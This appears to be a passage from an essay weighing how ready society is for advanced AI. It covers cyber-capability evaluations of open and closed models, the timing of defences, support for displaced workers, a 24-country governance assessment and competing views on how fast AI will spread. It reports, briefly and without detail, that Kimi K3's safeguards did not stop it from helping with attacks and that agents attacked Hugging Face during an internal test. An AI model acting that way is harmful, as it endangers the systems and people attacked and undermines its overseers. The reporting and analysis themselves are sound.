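AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a longer exercise, models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. A long run cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

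These results show what attackers might be able to do, but not how well anyone is defended. The simulated networks had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests also cannot show how many hospitals have installed their updates. AISI warns that open models may not repeat the unusually large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

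An early check is inconclusive. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models. But Kimi K3 came out only about three months after the April models, a shorter gap than any lag AISI had measured. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was still the best open model yet at cyber tasks, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

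Defenders against biological misuse have more places to intervene. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can require better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in these checks. The trial with 153 novices described earlier measured only one of the barriers, lack of laboratory skill. It did not test whether a supplier would catch a suspicious order or how quickly a country could contain an outbreak.

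### A defence that arrives late

The lag matters because defences take time to install. Suppose that defenders start work on the day a closed model shows a new ability. If they need T months, and open models match the ability after g months, then:

months without protection = T − g

A hospital group that needs 12 months to replace its vulnerable equipment would finish five to eight months late. It could finish on time if the work took four months or less.

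Delaying the closed model's release might help, depending on what happens in the meantime. Open developers may need the release to catch up, for example because they train their own models on the closed model's outputs, or they may get there independently. The table compares when a 12-month defence would be ready with when open models match the ability.

| Release of the closed model | Open developers need the release to catch up | Open developers catch up regardless |
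|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5 to 8 months late | 5 to 8 months late |
| Six-month delay, defenders start at once | Between 1 month early and 2 months late | 5 to 8 months late |
| Six-month delay, defenders start at release | 5 to 8 months late | 11 to 14 months late |

A delay helps most if defenders can use the time and open developers depend on the release. If the company keeps the model secret and open developers do not need it, the delay makes matters worse, because defenders lose six months they could have spent working. In either case, the delay has the benefit of keeping criminals from misusing the closed model for six months.

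Anthropic's project to fix the flaws that Mythos exposed gave some defenders this kind of head start. Kapoor and Narayanan call such projects important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are among the least defended.

Delaying a release does not get anything installed, and it does not bind other developers. Cutting the installation time from 12 months to six would achieve as much as the best case in the table, and would work whether or not open developers needed the release.

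The same applies to slowing AI development as a whole. In June, Anthropic said the world should have the option of a slowdown or pause so that "societal structures" and alignment research could keep up. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, saw "zero chance" of one, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*. Even if he is wrong, a pause would leave society no better prepared unless people used it to prepare.

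### Support for displaced workers

The US unemployment rate, the most familiar measure of whether AI is putting people out of work, is reassuring so far. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the writer Derek Thompson, who observed that unemployment was below 5 per cent and economic growth was average. Employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that looked vulnerable to automation.

A low national unemployment rate can hide severe job losses in one occupation. The American labour force is about 170 million people. If an occupation with a million workers lost half of them, and none found another job, the unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points. The rate also leaves out people who have given up looking for work.

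The unemployment rate indicates how many people need help but not how much they would get. Most American states pay unemployment benefits for at most 26 weeks, which suits a worker between similar jobs better than one whose occupation is disappearing. To judge society's readiness, someone would have to measure how much of their income displaced workers keep, for how long, and how many find decent work after retraining.

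### What 24 governments have in place

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, provides the broadest recent evidence on emergency response, public institutions and public participation. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Researchers at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the writing, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led the programme behind it.

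The assessors examined 24 countries on 22 indicators, grouped into six dimensions. They split the indicators into 130 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They relied mainly on official documents, such as laws, government announcements and membership lists. To count, laws and institutions had to be in place by 31 August 2026, and actions such as exercises and investigations had to date from January 2024 or later.

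The assessors put each country in one of five tiers on each indicator, depending on which facts they found. They describe the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements". They did not add up the results or rank the countries.

| Dimension | Ratings in the top two tiers | Most widespread arrangement | Least widespread arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 countries) | Resources and oversight for the government's own AI work (7) |
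| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Identifying and monitoring risks (16) | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| Cooperation and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency (10) | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Control over deployment (5) |
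| Accountability | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about a third of countries) | Governance of data, supply chains and open models (5) |

The 13 high-income countries did better overall than the eight upper-middle-income countries and the three poorer ones, and the latter two groups had similar results. The three poorer countries, Egypt, Ethiopia and India, are too few and too different to represent poorer countries in general.

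About 40 per cent of the 24 countries reached one of the top two tiers for emergency response. To do so, a country needed an emergency plan that covered AI, a supporting arrangement such as coordination between agencies, and at least one relevant exercise or actual incident since January 2024. One exercise in 32 months could therefore meet the last requirement, even if it went badly. Developers' crisis exercises do not make up for a lack of public ones, because public agencies would have to keep the water and power running.

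Only seven countries reached the top two tiers for organising and funding their own AI governance. To qualify, a country needed a permanent body or post, binding rules for the government's own use of AI, and some supporting investment or oversight. Meeting these criteria is weak evidence of competence, because an agency can have a budget and rules but nobody who could understand a warning from a frontier developer.

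The figure for public participation was nearly 40 per cent. To count, a government had to hold a consultation on AI policy and then either explain how it had handled the comments or provide a way to complain. A government could meet this standard without the public's consent, for example by reporting that most people objected and then going ahead with its policy.

None of the 22 indicators covers income support for people who lose their jobs. The closest is the public participation indicator, which includes whether a country has a national programme for AI education or skills.

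The assessors tried to distinguish plans from practice. A country with a national strategy and ethical principles but no binding rules falls in the second-lowest tier for laws and policies. Several indicators require evidence that officials have investigated, tested or responded to something.

Even a record of action does not prove that a government can cope. An assessor could have learned from official documents that Services Australia had an inbox for security tips, but not that OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach would go unnoticed there for more than a day. The assessor would have had to send a test message to find out whether anyone was reading the inbox.

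The method can also underrate a country. A government with a reporting channel and a reporting law could not reach the top two tiers for incident reporting unless it had also published a record of an actual incident. General cybersecurity and data protection rules did not count, though hospitals need protection from attacks whether or not the attacker uses AI. If the assessors found no public evidence of an arrangement, they recorded it as absent.

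### Preparation that cannot wait

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), reject the view that these gaps are no cause for worry because advanced AI might soon fill them. On that view, if superintelligence is misaligned, no other preparation will matter, and if it is aligned, it can solve the remaining problems.

They expect that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, but people and institutions would not speed up to match. They calculate that if events had moved ten times as fast in the 20th century, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum.

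Some problems would also arrive before the AI that could solve them. A small group might use moderately advanced AI to take over a country or a company. More capable systems could not then undo the takeover, because the same group would control them.

Other problems will arrive later, but there may be only one chance to deal with them. Treaties take years to negotiate, and public officials take years to train or replace. Early rules can also last for decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has stood for almost 60 years.

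Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The US and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reached superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them. The expected share is the same, so the preference depends on each additional gain mattering less. If a country's satisfaction rose with the square root of its share, for example:

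guaranteed fifth: √0.2 ≈ 0.45

one-in-five chance of everything: 0.2 × √1 = 0.2

Once one side had won, it would have superintelligence and no longer have a reason to share, so it might break its promise. This is the weakest part of the argument. The bargain works only if the two countries can also agree on a way to enforce it that would still bind the winner.

Preparation can also help society benefit from AI sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the strongest models available to the public. Governments can change their purchasing rules and train staff before a crisis. They could also agree in advance on a trigger for emergency plans, such as AI automating half the work of machine learning researchers. This might keep officials from dismissing a series of small advances, though they would need reliable evidence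 from inside AI developers to know when the trigger had been reached.

Some work can wait. Searching by hand for new medicines may achieve little if AI will soon do it much faster, and MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology. Their case for starting early is strongest where human processes cause delays, such as negotiating a treaty or taking 12 months to replace equipment. These delays would matter even if progress were much slower than MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

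### The case that society has time

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transition to take decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. A developer can improve its models quickly, but the later stages depend on people changing how they work, which would limit the pace of the transition however fast AI methods improved.

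Electricity is their main historical example. Its benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they organised and trained workers.

Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on doctors having spotted the illness. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to move into new work as AI makes existing tasks cheap.

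On this view, society can adapt as AI spreads. In a presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan said of people's preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." He and Kapoor later wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they did not mean to make adaptation sound trivial, and that resilience matters for gradual harms as well as catastrophes.

Kapoor and Narayanan think resilience has already worked in cybersecurity. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders benefited greatly because they had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems. Still, the early internet went through a period when teenagers could bring down major websites, and Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect the AI transition to be smooth either.

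They think restrictions on models are much less promising. Governments can track the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons require, but the basic techniques for building AI are widely known. A cheaper way of training models could defeat the restrictions, so governments would keep needing stronger powers to maintain them. They compare this with the American government's attempts to restrict encryption, which it eventually abandoned. Encryption now protects online banking.

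The employment data of 2026 fit their account well, since unemployment below 5 per cent is hard to reconcile with mass displacement. The data are weak evidence about the next few years, however, because they would look the same shortly before a wave of job losses. The best-known adoption figure in their essay is also old. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

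Adoption has been much faster in at least one workplace. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, up from a low single-digit percentage in early 2025, according to Scientific American. Anthropic is an easier case than most, since its staff build the tool and software can be tested automatically. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more useful work. But Anthropic's experience shows that an organisation can change how it works in little more than a year when the tool suits the job, so the first occupations affected might not have decades to adjust.

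*AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, makes the related objection that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but will not necessarily continue to resemble those of earlier technologies.

The argument from slow adoption is weakest on security. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers don't need to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and they rely on resilience to deal with misuse. Some harms don't require a release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an internal test, although Kapoor and Narayanan had written in their original essay that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it.

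Slow adoption can also leave defenders behind. Hospitals that take years to change how they use software may take as long to adopt AI-assisted defences, while criminals can start using AI within days. Software companies can shorten the delay by automatically updating millions of computers, but this does little for old medical equipment that no longer receives updates, or for a small agency with nobody to run the new tools.

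Kapoor and Narayanan would respond by spending more on defence, including security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for people who report flaws in those systems. They argue that this work is urgent because restricting models would gain at most a few months. But they call governments' record on resilience underwhelming, and say that the US federal government is not known for the kind of coordination this work requires. Society has not yet funded these defences, so it does not seem to be on track.
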